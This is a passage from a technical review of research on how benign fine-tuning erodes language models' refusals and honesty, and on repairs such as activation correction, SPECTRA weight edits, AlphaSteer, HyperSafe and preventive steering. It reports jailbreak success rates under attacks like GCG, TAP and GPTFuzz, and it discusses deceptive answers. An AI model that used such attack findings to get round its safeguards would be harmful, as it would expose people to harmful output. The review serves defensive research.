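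Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal over compliance. They conclude that the final layers cause the failure. But this state directly sets the token scores, so copying it would restore nearly all of the preference even if the damage began in earlier layers. Chhabra and colleagues found that the refusal signal in the medical Llama-2 had already weakened before layer 13.

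Another theory explains sudden failure without assuming a curved path through the weights. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) calculate how a training step changes the probability $\pi$ of a safe reply in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. The change contains the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, so it is small while the model is nearly certain to refuse and grows as that certainty falls.

The theory also predicts that narrow safety training is easier to reverse. In its simplest version, the main force pulling a safe model away from safe replies is proportional to the sum of the squared token probabilities in those replies. This sum is 1 when the replies always open the same way and 0.1 when they have ten equally likely openings. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* likewise found that varied openings can make refusals harder to remove. If so, how well an anchor holds may depend partly on how the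 original model learned to refuse.

### Which inputs should the anchor use?

Springer and colleagues prove a lemma that bears directly on this choice. If the original model is optimal, the safety loss equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{safety prompts}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The loss is defined as the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over ideal responses. It equals the KL divergence if the original model's responses are exactly the ideal ones. Otherwise, the divergence still measures how far the model has departed from its original behavior, but some departures may be improvements.

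The average is taken over safety prompts, not the customer's data. Suppose two models answer every math problem identically, but on a harmful request the original refuses with probability 99% and the fine-tuned model with probability 1%. If refusal and compliance are the only possible replies to that request, the divergence is zero on the math problems and about 4.5 on the harmful request. So a small divergence on task data does not limit the divergence on harmful prompts. This suggests using harmful prompts as anchor inputs, like those of Lu and colleagues. That is an inference, because Springer and colleagues note that the two sets of prompts may differ but don't discuss anchor inputs.

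Divergence on task data can still help predict forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on math, science questions and tool use. Divergence from the original model on the new task explained 71% of the variation in how much the models forgot on other benchmarks. In a small image network, divergence explained 96% of the variation, while the size of the change in hidden states explained only 52 to 55%. This may be part of why LDIFS did little in language models. Of the methods tested, training on correct labels chosen to minimize divergence made the image network forget least.

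None of these tests measured refusals, and the relationship between divergence and forgetting is not always so close. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52, and larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Even a measure that predicts forgetting well in ordinary training may become less reliable once it is penalized, because training then favors changes that the penalty doesn't measure.

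The choice of inputs also affects what the model can learn. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyze training on a task with an added penalty of strength $\lambda$ on safety examples. Their bound on the safety loss falls as $\lambda$ increases and as the examples more closely match the original safety data. The loss in task performance is at most

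$$\lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both datasets}} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{\mu}(x)\,\Vert\,\mu_{\text{task}}(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat{D}(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in the safety examples, and $\hat{\mu}(x)$ and $\mu_{\text{task}}(x)$ are the answers that the safety and task datasets teach. If the original model writes the safety answers, the penalty becomes an output anchor. The bound is zero when the datasets share no prompts. When the anchor is applied to the training data, every prompt is shared, and in that setting Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty did stop a model from learning redefined operators.

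The zero bound assumes that a model can change its answer to one prompt without changing its answer to any other. Real models use the same weights for all prompts, which is why benign training can weaken refusals. Chen and colleagues did find less conflict when the two kinds of data differed more, but they used a general instruction dataset in place of safety data and measured losses instead of refusals.

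*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that benign data do more damage when they resemble the data used for safety training. Together with the bound, this suggests that the customers who most need an anchor may also lose the most by using it. A hospital's questions about drug doses, for example, are much closer to harmful requests than school math problems are.

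## Repairs made after fine-tuning

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can correct its hidden states while it runs, edit its weights, or train it a little further.

### Replacing the fine-tuned state

The most literal repair is the correction from the two-number example, which runs both models on the same text and moves the fine-tuned state $h_\theta$ toward the original state $h_0$:

$$h' = h_\theta + P\,(h_0 - h_\theta)$$

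If the projection $P$ keeps every direction and the repair acts on the final hidden state, then $h' = h_0$. The output layer computes the token scores from this state, so if fine-tuning left that layer unchanged, the next-token probabilities match the original model's. Repairing the state at every token then makes the whole reply follow the original model's distribution, which removes every effect of the fine-tuning. LoRA usually leaves the output layer unchanged because developers mostly add it to the attention and MLP matrices, but full fine-tuning can change that layer.

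A useful repair must therefore restore only some directions or act only on some prompts. Its benefit also has to justify the extra memory and computation. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, so keeping both the original and the fine-tuned model takes 32 GB. With LoRA, one copy is enough, but each token still needs two passes. Correcting layer 13 of 32 adds only about 40% to the computation, because the original model has to run only its first 13 layers. Correcting only the last token of the prompt requires one extra pass over the prompt and no extra computation afterwards.

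### Experiments with copied states

Few experiments have copied the original model's states into a fine-tuned model, and most of those aimed to locate damage rather than build a usable repair. Guo and colleagues came closest to full replacement. They copied the original last-layer state into a fine-tuned Llama model, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. The figure should be 100% if the output layer is unchanged, but they used full fine-tuning, so small changes to that layer may explain the remaining 3.1%.

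The researchers replaced the state only where the model predicts the first token of its reply, so the result doesn't show that the model would complete a refusal. Another of their tests gives some evidence on whether it would. They made fine-tuned models begin each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. In a model that had received about 10,000 extra safety examples before the benign fine-tuning, attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. In one that had received only 256, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. Restoring the opening of a refusal therefore seems to work better when the model had more safety training before the benign fine-tuning.

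Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, tested the projected version of the repair. With a unit refusal direction $v$ from the original model, they computed

$$h' = h_\theta + \lambda\,(v^{\top}h_0 - v^{\top}h_\theta)\,v$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is the formula above with $P = vv^{\top}$. They applied it to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B after removing refusals in three ways: editing the refusal direction out of the weights, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and ordinary training on 64 harmful examples. They tried many layers and strengths and reported the best results. The repair worked well after the weight edit, partly after reinforcement learning, and not at all after ordinary training on harmful examples.

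The repair's success after the weight edit is unsurprising, because it restores exactly what the edit removed. Reinforcement learning left much of the refusal component in place, so $v^{\top}h_0 - v^{\top}h_\theta$ is small and the repair adds little. The failure after ordinary harmful training is more informative, because that training had reduced the component and restoring it still didn't help. But this training was unusually destructive. It used a learning rate 100 times that of the reinforcement learning, and Llama's score on school math fell from 76.9% to 2.4%. Kabir and Tiganj did not test the repair after benign fine-tuning, which usually does less damage.

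*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared a safety-trained model with the less safe model it was trained from. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons (single values inside each MLP) from the safer model into the other recovered over 90% of the safer model's safety. These neurons made up only 3 to 6% of the total, so a repair may not need to copy the whole state. However, the experiment did not test a model that had lost its refusals in later fine-tuning. Researchers have also tried restoring neurons related to honesty.

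Some repairs store a few vectors from a second model in advance so that they don't have to run it later. *InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes steering vectors from a safety-aligned model and uses them to correct another model's states on harmful inputs. SafetyLock (2024) takes its directions from the original model that the fine-tuned model was derived from. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) argues that users of specialized models often have no access to that original, and proposes using guidance from a different model family instead.

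### How SPECTRA edits the weights

Chhabra and colleagues used SPECTRA to strengthen the refusal signal in released models. The method writes the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. It requires no training and does not slow the edited model.

The edit applies to the matrices that write the attention and MLP outputs of one layer into the residual stream. Let $W$ be such a matrix, $x$ its input and $y = Wx$ its output. Chhabra and colleagues run the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts, collect many outputs $y$, and find the directions that account for most of their size. If $\Pi$ is the projection onto those directions and $r$ is the original model's refusal direction, the new matrix is

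$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\Pi W$$

Multiplying by $x$ shows what the edit does:

$$W'x = y + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi y)\, r$$

The edited layer adds the refusal direction to its output, as steering does, but how much it adds depends on the input. The amount is proportional to $r^{\top}\Pi y$, the refusal component of the layer's output before the edit, measured within the chosen directions. Harmful prompts usually produce a larger component than harmless ones, so they receive more steering.

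SPECTRA in effect amplifies the refusal component that a layer already writes. Suppose a layer writes a component of 3 on a harmful prompt and −1 on a harmless one. Steering that adds 3 to both gives 6 and 2, which pushes the harmless prompt toward refusal as well. Doubling them gives 6 and −2, which may be why SPECTRA causes so few false refusals. But SPECTRA also strengthens the refusal component on a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous, and it has little effect if an attack has already reduced the component to nearly zero.

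Chhabra and colleagues credit the selectivity largely to $\Pi$, arguing that harmless outputs fall mostly outside the directions it keeps. That doesn't follow from the algebra, and $\Pi$ is a loose filter. For two of the Llama models it keeps 2,096 of 4,096 dimensions, so even a random output would retain about half its squared length. The choice of $r$ seems to matter more, judging by their measurements. With $\Pi$ applied, the edit distinguished harmful from harmless prompts strongly along the original model's refusal direction at the last prompt token, but only weakly along the fine-tuned model's own direction.

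This difference also appeared in attack success rates. In the medical Llama-2, Chhabra and colleagues tried the edit without $\Pi$, using each model's direction at each model's preferred layer. The table gives the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends a string to the prompt. The rate was 31% before any edit.

| Direction | At the fine-tuned model's layer | At the original model's layer |
|---|---|---|
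| Original model's | 4% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned model's | 25% | 27% |

The best repair takes its direction from the original model and its location from the fine-tuned one. Copying both from the original would have worked much less well in this case.

### SPECTRA's results

The main experiments used the five released models that Chhabra and colleagues had found to be vulnerable to attack. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after the edit. GPTFuzz and TAP generate jailbreak prompts without access to the model's weights. The last column gives the rates for harmful requests in each model's own field.

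| Model | Plain requests | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 8.8 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama-2, legal | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 15 → 13 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama-2, financial | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 68.6 → 7 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, financial | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 64.7 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

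The financial Gemma improved most. It answered 102 of 142 harmful finance requests before the edit and 10 after. The financial Llama-2 improved far less. GCG still succeeded 47% of the time, and the edit did not change the success rate of GPTFuzz or of an attack that manipulates how the model picks its tokens (29% before and after). If GCG works by suppressing the refusal component, it may leave too little for SPECTRA to amplify in this model. Measuring the component during an attack would test this.

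Four of the five models had lost little or none of their refusal of plain requests before SPECTRA, so their results concern resistance to attacks and to requests from their own field. Only the results for the financial Gemma show that SPECTRA can restore refusals of plain requests that a model had been answering.

Chhabra and colleagues optimized the GCG attack strings against the edited models as well, which made the test more demanding. But the test was also lenient, because they tuned the strength $\alpha$ and the rank of $\Pi$ separately for each model and measured GCG success in their published sweep of $\alpha$. Someone repairing a new model would need to repeat this tuning, and the repair might work less well against an attack that wasn't used in the tuning.

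### False refusals and lost capability

Chhabra and colleagues measured false refusals by giving each model 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca before and after each repair. The table shows the average rise in false refusals across the five models.

| Method | What it does | Rise in false refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | adds a refusal direction on every prompt | 94.0 |
| CAST | adds one only if the prompt's states meet a condition | 61.9 |
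| Steer2Edit | turns steering into weight edits | 20.1 |
| SafeMERGE | merges selected layers with a safe model's | 15.0 |
| ROSI | writes a refusal direction into the weights | 7.5 |
| SPECTRA | writes one in, scaled by the input | 0.2 |

SPECTRA raised false refusals by at most 1.3 points, in the financial Gemma. The differences between methods are large, but the comparison doesn't give the rivals' attack success rates at the same settings. Models whose false refusals rose by 94 points must have been refusing almost everything, and a weaker version of the same steering would have caused fewer false refusals. A fair test would first set every method to the same level of protection. Alpaca also contains few harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

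The edit hardly changed average capability, though some models lost points on particular tests. The financial Gemma, which gained the most safety, also had the largest losses, falling from 91.0% to 86.0% on yes/no reading questions and from 80.5% to 77.0% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The legal Llama-2 lost 2.5 points on a commonsense test and about 2 on a legal one, while the financial Llama-2 gained 3.5 points on a commonsense test and 3.3 on a finance one. The medical models' scores on both medical exams did not change. All the general scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 questions per test. A change of two or three points is therefore only a handful of answers, but the five-point fall is harder to attribute to chance.

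### Leaving harmless states alone

Where SPECTRA relies on harmless prompts having a small refusal component, AlphaSteer makes the correction close to zero on a chosen set of harmless prompts by construction. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed steering vector with one that a matrix $\Delta$ computes from the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h, \qquad \Delta = M P_0$$

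The method records the states of many harmless prompts and finds the directions in which these states have almost no component. $P_0$ is the projection onto those directions, so $P_0h$, and therefore $\Delta h$, is nearly zero for any such prompt. $M$ is then chosen by least squares so that $\Delta h$ is close to a refusal direction when $h$ comes from a jailbreak prompt. CWAC's weight constraint uses the same mathematics with harmful prompts in place of harmless ones, to keep training from changing the model's outputs on them.

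Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on three models against seven kinds of jailbreak. Each cell shows, in percent, the share of jailbreaks the model resisted, the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered, and its accuracy on school math.

| Model | No steering | Fixed vector | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 / 92.4 / 81 | 100.0 / 4.0 / 65 | 80.6 / 90.0 / 0 | 91.9 / 91.2 / 84 |
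| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 / 97.2 / 96 | 100.0 / 71.6 / 1 | 67.3 / 93.6 / 0 | 97.3 / 95.6 / 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7 / 82.0 / 79 | 99.4 / 6.0 / 0 | 73.0 / 76.4 / 0 | 98.2 / 79.2 / 79 |

AlphaSteer protected nearly as well as the fixed vector and barely reduced performance in ordinary use. It lost at most 2.8 points on XSTest, which is a harder test than Alpaca because its safe prompts are meant to sound dangerous. Sheng and colleagues attribute CAST's zero scores in math to a condition that mistakes math problems for malicious prompts. That explanation makes the high false-refusal rate in the SPECTRA comparison more believable.

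These were standard chat models, and no customer's fine-tuning had damaged their refusals. To use AlphaSteer as a repair, a developer could add the customer's own data to the harmless prompts, so that $\Delta h$ would also be near zero on the customer's task. This would protect what the model had learned, but it might leave fewer directions for steering.

For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 harmful requests that particular models had answered. For each one, they generated 19 variants with the same harmful intent and 10 harmless prompts that shared its structure or key words. They then applied AlphaSteer, CAST and two other steering methods to four models. Methods that strongly suppressed answers to the harmful variants could also cause many refusals of the harmless prompts, even when scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. Nobody has tested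 SPECTRA on harmless prompts like these, where its false refusals are most likely to appear.

### Routing harmful prompts to a refusal

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) adds a small side network to the fine-tuned model without changing the model's weights or hidden states. The network reads the hidden states and scores each prompt for harm. Prompts that score above a threshold receive a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual.

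Each fine-tuned model needs its own side network, but the side network doesn't have to be trained separately for each one. A user runs about 50 prompts from the fine-tuned model's field through that model and, at every layer, averages the last token's hidden state across the prompts. A second network, trained on many models fine-tuned from the same original, converts these averages into weights for the side network. The averages reflect how fine-tuning has shifted the model's hidden states, although the method never explicitly subtracts the original model's states.

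Aliev and colleagues trained the system on models fine-tuned on 18 datasets and tested it on models fine-tuned on four others, then repeated this with two other splits. Over the 12 test datasets, the average share of harmful replies on three benchmarks fell from 22–23% to at most 0.1% for Llama-3 8B, and from 19–31% to at most 0.1% for Qwen2 7B. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen.

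The losses were uneven. Llama-3 dropped from 94.1% to 90.6% on news topics and from 37.8% to 34.4% on Dolly's general instructions. Every prompt below the threshold reaches the unchanged model, so these losses must come from harmless prompts that the side network blocked, including at least 3.5% of the news articles.

HyperSafe also made the models safer than the original Llama-3, which gave harmful replies to 4% of requests on two of the benchmarks, so it is better described as a filter trained on harmful prompts than as a restoration of the original's behavior. It is unclear how much HyperSafe needs to be tailored to each model. A side network generated for a LoRA model worked equally well on a model fully fine-tuned for the same task, and replacing the field-specific prompts with generic ones reduced accuracy on some tasks but did not reduce safety.

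### Repair from a single example

The simplest repair is a little more training on refusals. *Safety at One Shot* reports that one example is enough. The example pairs a question about bypassing system security checks with a one-line refusal. The fine-tuned model trains on it ten times, which takes a minute or two.

The researchers chose the example from 256 candidates with a criterion that contains two output anchors. With $p_0$ for the original model, $p_\theta$ for the fine-tuned one and $p_w$ for the repaired one, they minimized

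$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmful}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\Vert\, p_w)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_w)\big]$$

plus a term that favors using few examples. The repaired model should match the original on harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model on the task. This states the aim of a good repair more precisely than any of the state corrections do, but it only guides the choice of example. The training itself is ordinary imitation of one refusal.

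The table gives attack success rates, with task scores in parentheses, all in percent. The harmful dataset had 100 examples, and the benign task was writing database queries.

| Model | Original | After harmful data | Repaired | After benign task | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 18.5 (98.3) | 0.0 (98.3) |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 34.5 (85.6) | 17.0 (85.4) |
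| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 | 27.0 (99.2) | 9.7 (99.1) |

Every model ended slightly safer than the original. GPT-4.1 also recovered, from 12.4% to 0%, although OpenAI's service required at least ten examples. One refusal can stand in for many, perhaps because different refusals cause overlapping weight changes. The choice of example still matters, however. After harmful training of Llama-2, three general examples brought attack success down to 0.3% or less, but an example about malware left it at 16.4%. Adding more safety examples improved safety only a little further and reduced task performance.

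When Aliev and colleagues tried the method on their own fine-tuned models, it again removed most harmful replies but severely damaged performance on some tasks. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0% for Llama-3 and from 73.0% to 66.6% for Qwen2. Llama-3's scores barely changed on six of the 12 tasks but fell from 86.6% to 18.8% on science questions and from 54.9% to 16.4% on one set of general instructions. The original Llama-3 had scored 87.7% on the science questions, so the repair did more than undo the fine-tuning.

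One possible cause is that the model began giving its newly learned refusal to ordinary questions. Most of the large losses in Llama-3 were on open-ended questions and instructions, which look more like the training example than database queries do, though the science questions don't fit this pattern. Reading the failed replies would show whether this happened. Repeating the refusal ten times may also be too much for some models, in which case fewer repetitions would help.

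Guo and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after training on 100 ordinary instructions, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Most capability scores stayed level or rose slightly. But accuracy on yes/no reading questions fell from 66.5% to 55.8% for Llama and from 78.6% to 65.5% for Qwen in the fully fine-tuned models that had received the most safety training beforehand. The corresponding LoRA models lost less than one percentage point.

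## Evidence on honesty

All of these repairs are meant to restore refusals of harmful requests. A hospital or law firm may worry just as much about a model that has stopped saying "I don't know", but researchers have studied this problem far less.

### Three meanings of honesty

Honesty covers at least three abilities. Self-knowledge means the model's internal states differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Self-expression means acting on that difference by declining to answer or admitting doubt. Non-deception means not asserting something that contradicts what the model would otherwise say is true.

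A model can lack self-knowledge without deceiving anyone, as when it sincerely names the wrong capital city. But if it names the right capital when asked plainly and a wrong one when its instructions reward lying, it is being deceptive, because it can give the correct answer.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies self-knowledge and self-expression. Work on persona vectors, described below, measures hallucination (invented content) and sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). Both overlap with honesty, but neither is the same as self-knowledge, self-expression or deception. Only a few studies test deception after fine-tuning.

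### Does self-knowledge survive fine-tuning?

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and tested it on FalseQA, which contains answerable questions and questions that rest on a false premise. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that compute $w^{\top}h + b$ from a hidden state $h$ and predict "unanswerable" if the result is high.

In the most important test, Shi and colleagues took probes trained on the original model, froze $w$ and $b$, and applied them to the fine-tuned model's states. The probes still separated unanswerable from answerable questions well, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a random unanswerable question scores higher than a random answerable one. The fine-tuned model's states therefore still encoded the distinction, in roughly the same direction as before.

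Shi and colleagues' second piece of evidence is how quickly honesty recovers. They trained the fine-tuned model on examples that teach it to say "I don't know", and its honesty recovered after about 60 training steps. If fine-tuning had erased the model's self-knowledge, the model would have had to learn it again, which should take longer. They conclude that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to express its self-knowledge, but not the self-knowledge.

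The probes alone can't prove this. Nobody could answer a question with a false premise, so a probe may detect odd questions rather than gaps in this model's knowledge. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which probes predict whether Llama 3.2 3B's answer will be right. They beat predictions from the prompt's text by about 21 points on one set of factual questions and 18 on another, even after questions the model refused were excluded. Running such a probe before and after fine-tuning would test self-knowledge more directly.

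AUROC can also stay high when a signal weakens, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* applied frozen harmfulness probes to 138 fine-tuned models. The probes worked as well as before at the last token of the request. But in models whose refusals had weakened, the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the last token before the reply fell to a median of 38% of its original value, while AUROC there never dropped below 0.981. The honesty signal could have weakened in the same way without changing Shi and colleagues' result much.

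Finally, a probe shows what information a model's activations contain, but the model may not use that information. Better separation between honest and dishonest conditions also doesn't imply better behavior. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes distinguished these conditions more accurately after researchers trained five models on wrong answers.

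### Restoring the neurons that matter for honesty

Shi and colleagues' repair, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), needs the original weights, 128 examples about honesty and 128 from the customer's task. It first estimates how much each neuron matters to each set. The importance $s$ is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's weights, and the priority is

$$r = s_{\text{honesty}} \log\frac{s_{\text{honesty}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

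A neuron that matters equally to both gets a priority of zero. HCNR selects the top half of the neurons in each weight matrix by priority, then narrows the selection to the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed those neurons most. It resets the selected neurons, about 20% of the parameters, to their original weights.

The reset neurons now sit beside others that still have their fine-tuned weights. HCNR therefore adjusts the reset ones to reduce

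$$\lVert W_{\text{repaired}}X - W_{\text{original}}X \rVert^2$$

where $X$ holds a layer's inputs on the honesty examples. This has the same form as a whole-state anchor, although it acts after training and on each layer's outputs.

Suppose an output is a weighted sum of two inputs, and fine-tuning changes the weights from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.5, 2)$. HCNR resets the first weight, giving $(1, 2)$. If both inputs are 1 on honesty data, the original output was 2 and the fine-tuned output was 2.5, but the reset raises it to 3, further from the original. Lowering the first weight to 0 brings the output back to 2. A task example with inputs $(0, 1)$ still gives 2, as it did after fine-tuning. In a real layer, HCNR computes the best adjustment for each fine-tuned weight separately and adds them up, which only approximates the best joint adjustment.

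### More "I don't know", but how selective?

Shi and colleagues use an F1 score and a refusal gap. The F1 score combines the share of refusals that are on unanswerable questions with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. The gap is the better test of self-knowledge, because a model that refuses everything can get a decent F1 score but has a gap of zero.

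In fact, the two numbers together reveal how often the model refuses answerable questions. If a benchmark has equal numbers of both kinds, and the model refuses a share $a$ of the unanswerable and $b$ of the answerable questions, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1 + a + b}, \qquad \text{gap} = a - b$$

The last column below gives the value of $b$ from these equations. The assumption of equal numbers seems right for the first four benchmarks, since on two of them a rival method with a gap of only 1 or 2 points scored 67%, which is what constant refusal would give. SelfAware appears to have unequal numbers. All figures are percentages or percentage points for the HotpotQA model, before and after the repair.

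| Benchmark | F1 | Refusal gap | Answerable questions refused (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.5 → 68.3 | 23.3 → 17.6 | 26 → 71 |
| NEC (nonexistent concepts) | 35.5 → 71.9 | 13.8 → 35.8 | 10 → 46 |
| RefuNQ (altered real questions) | 32.4 → 71.7 | 17.1 → 38.0 | 3 → 41 |
| KUQ (known and unknown questions) | 68.5 → 82.9 | 50.1 → 62.0 | 4 → 30 |
| SelfAware | 67.0 → 69.4 | 51.1 → 59.8 | – |

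The gap grew on four of the five benchmarks, so the repair improved the model's ability to decline the right questions. But it also made the model refuse many more questions that have answers. On FalseQA, the gap shrank, so the higher F1 score came from refusing more questions overall.

This also weakens the evidence from the quick rebound, because part of what a model learns quickly may be a general tendency to decline to answer. In the main comparison, training on "I don't know" examples raised F1 on FalseQA from 56.5% to 68.6%, while the gap fell from 23.3 to 20.9 points.

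Accuracy on HotpotQA fell only slightly after the repair, from 30.65% to 30.3%, while methods that trained on "I don't know" examples ended between 27.05% and 29.6%. On a second model, fine-tuned on medical exam questions, the repair raised average F1 from 57.2% to 73.0% and the average gap from 34.6 to 46.2 points. That model's medical accuracy stayed at 10.3%, which is too low to show much about whether the repair preserves skill. HCNR took under four minutes, less than half the time of the fastest retraining method.

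Shi and colleagues' headline is that HCNR recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty. The natural formula would be

$$\frac{\text{repaired} - \text{fine-tuned}}{\text{original} - \text{fine-tuned}}$$

but the main text neither defines the figure nor lists the original models' scores. It can't be this share of the lost F1 in the HotpotQA run. Average F1 rose there from 52.0% to 72.8%, and if those 20.9 points were a third of the loss, the original would have scored about 115%. The figure looks more like a relative increase over the fine-tuned score. That increase was 40% for the HotpotQA model and 28% for the medical one, an average of 34%. If so, the headline doesn't tell us how close the repaired models came to the originals.

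Choosing the right neurons seems to matter less than the method's name implies. When Shi and colleagues reset random neurons but kept the adjustment that matches the original activations, the HotpotQA model still got about two thirds of the gain in F1 and just under half of the gain in the refusal gap. Resetting the chosen neurons without the adjustment gave a similar F1 but less than a fifth of the gain in the gap. Matching the original activations therefore accounted for much of the improvement in how selectively the model refused, which is encouraging for activation anchors.

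### When fine-tuning damages knowledge

A model can also become less reliable because it can no longer retrieve facts it used to know. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar facts. Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points from its peak, but stayed stable when the training data contained only familiar facts.

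The damage depended on how much the new facts resembled the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues invented cities with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and taught the model which countries they were in. Teaching it a million such facts lowered its accuracy on known facts by 39 points. When the cities had random identifiers instead of names, accuracy fell by at most 4 points.

A KL penalty cut the loss in the first experiment from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. The reference model was a copy already trained for one pass on familiar facts, so it had learned the answer format. The penalty also limited drift in hidden states, though it didn't act on them directly. In a run with invented cities, drift at a middle layer reached about 11% in ordinary training but stayed near 5% with the penalty. Drift was measured as one minus cosine similarity.

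These results don't contradict Shi and colleagues, since accuracy on known facts differs from readiness to admit ignorance. Kaplan and colleagues also allow that the model may still contain the facts and only be worse at recalling them. Still, we can't assume that "damaged expression" explains every false answer after fine-tuning.

### Steering during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits. To find one for hallucination, researchers collect a model's hidden states while it invents facts and while it avoids doing so, and subtract the second average from the first. Subtracting the resulting vector $v$ during use suppresses the trait. Preventive steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning,

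$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

and removes it afterwards.

Pushing a model toward an unwanted trait during training can, counterintuitively, keep it from learning that trait. Suppose the trait's coordinate is 0 in the original model and the training data fit best at 3. Ordinary training changes the weights to raise the coordinate to 3. If researchers instead add a vector that raises it by 3, the weights don't have to change to fit the data, and the coordinate returns to 0 when the vector is removed.

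*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for six traits, including hallucination and sycophancy. In ordinary training, the training signal pushed hidden states toward the trait. Adding the steering vector reversed the push in every case. Steering still worked when the researchers removed this part of the signal, but it protected less, so the reversal explains only part of the protection.

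Preventative steering differs from an anchor because it never compares the model's activations with the original model's. If the researchers in the example add 5 instead of 3, training lowers the model's own coordinate to −2, and it stays there once they remove the vector. An anchor would pull it back to 0. This kind of overshoot also occurs in experiments. When Chen and Arditi (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary medical data in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, steering pushed hallucination and sycophancy from their original levels to about zero. That reduction may be welcome, but it doesn't preserve the original model's behavior.

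In their main experiment, Chen and Arditi taught the model 1,000 new facts. Ordinary training raised its accuracy on them from 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more on other questions. Preventive steering during training kept hallucination at its original level, about 20 on a scale of 0 to 100, with accuracy at 79%. Steering only after training had the same effect on hallucination but cut accuracy to 37%.

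The results were weaker when the training data displayed the trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on such data, which raised trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the scores at the strongest steering tested. The last column shows the attack success rate on HarmBench for the models trained on hallucination data, without and with steering.

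| Model | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 59.8% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 27.9% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 76.4% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, which may explain some of the difference. Each result comes from a single run.

More surprisingly, steering against hallucination restored refusals far more than it reduced hallucination. Many of the responses that avoid hallucination are probably refusals to answer, so the hallucination vector may contain much of the refusal direction with its sign reversed. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so they would not have revealed these effects. Steering against sycophancy affected refusals less, and the direction of the effect differed between safety benchmarks.

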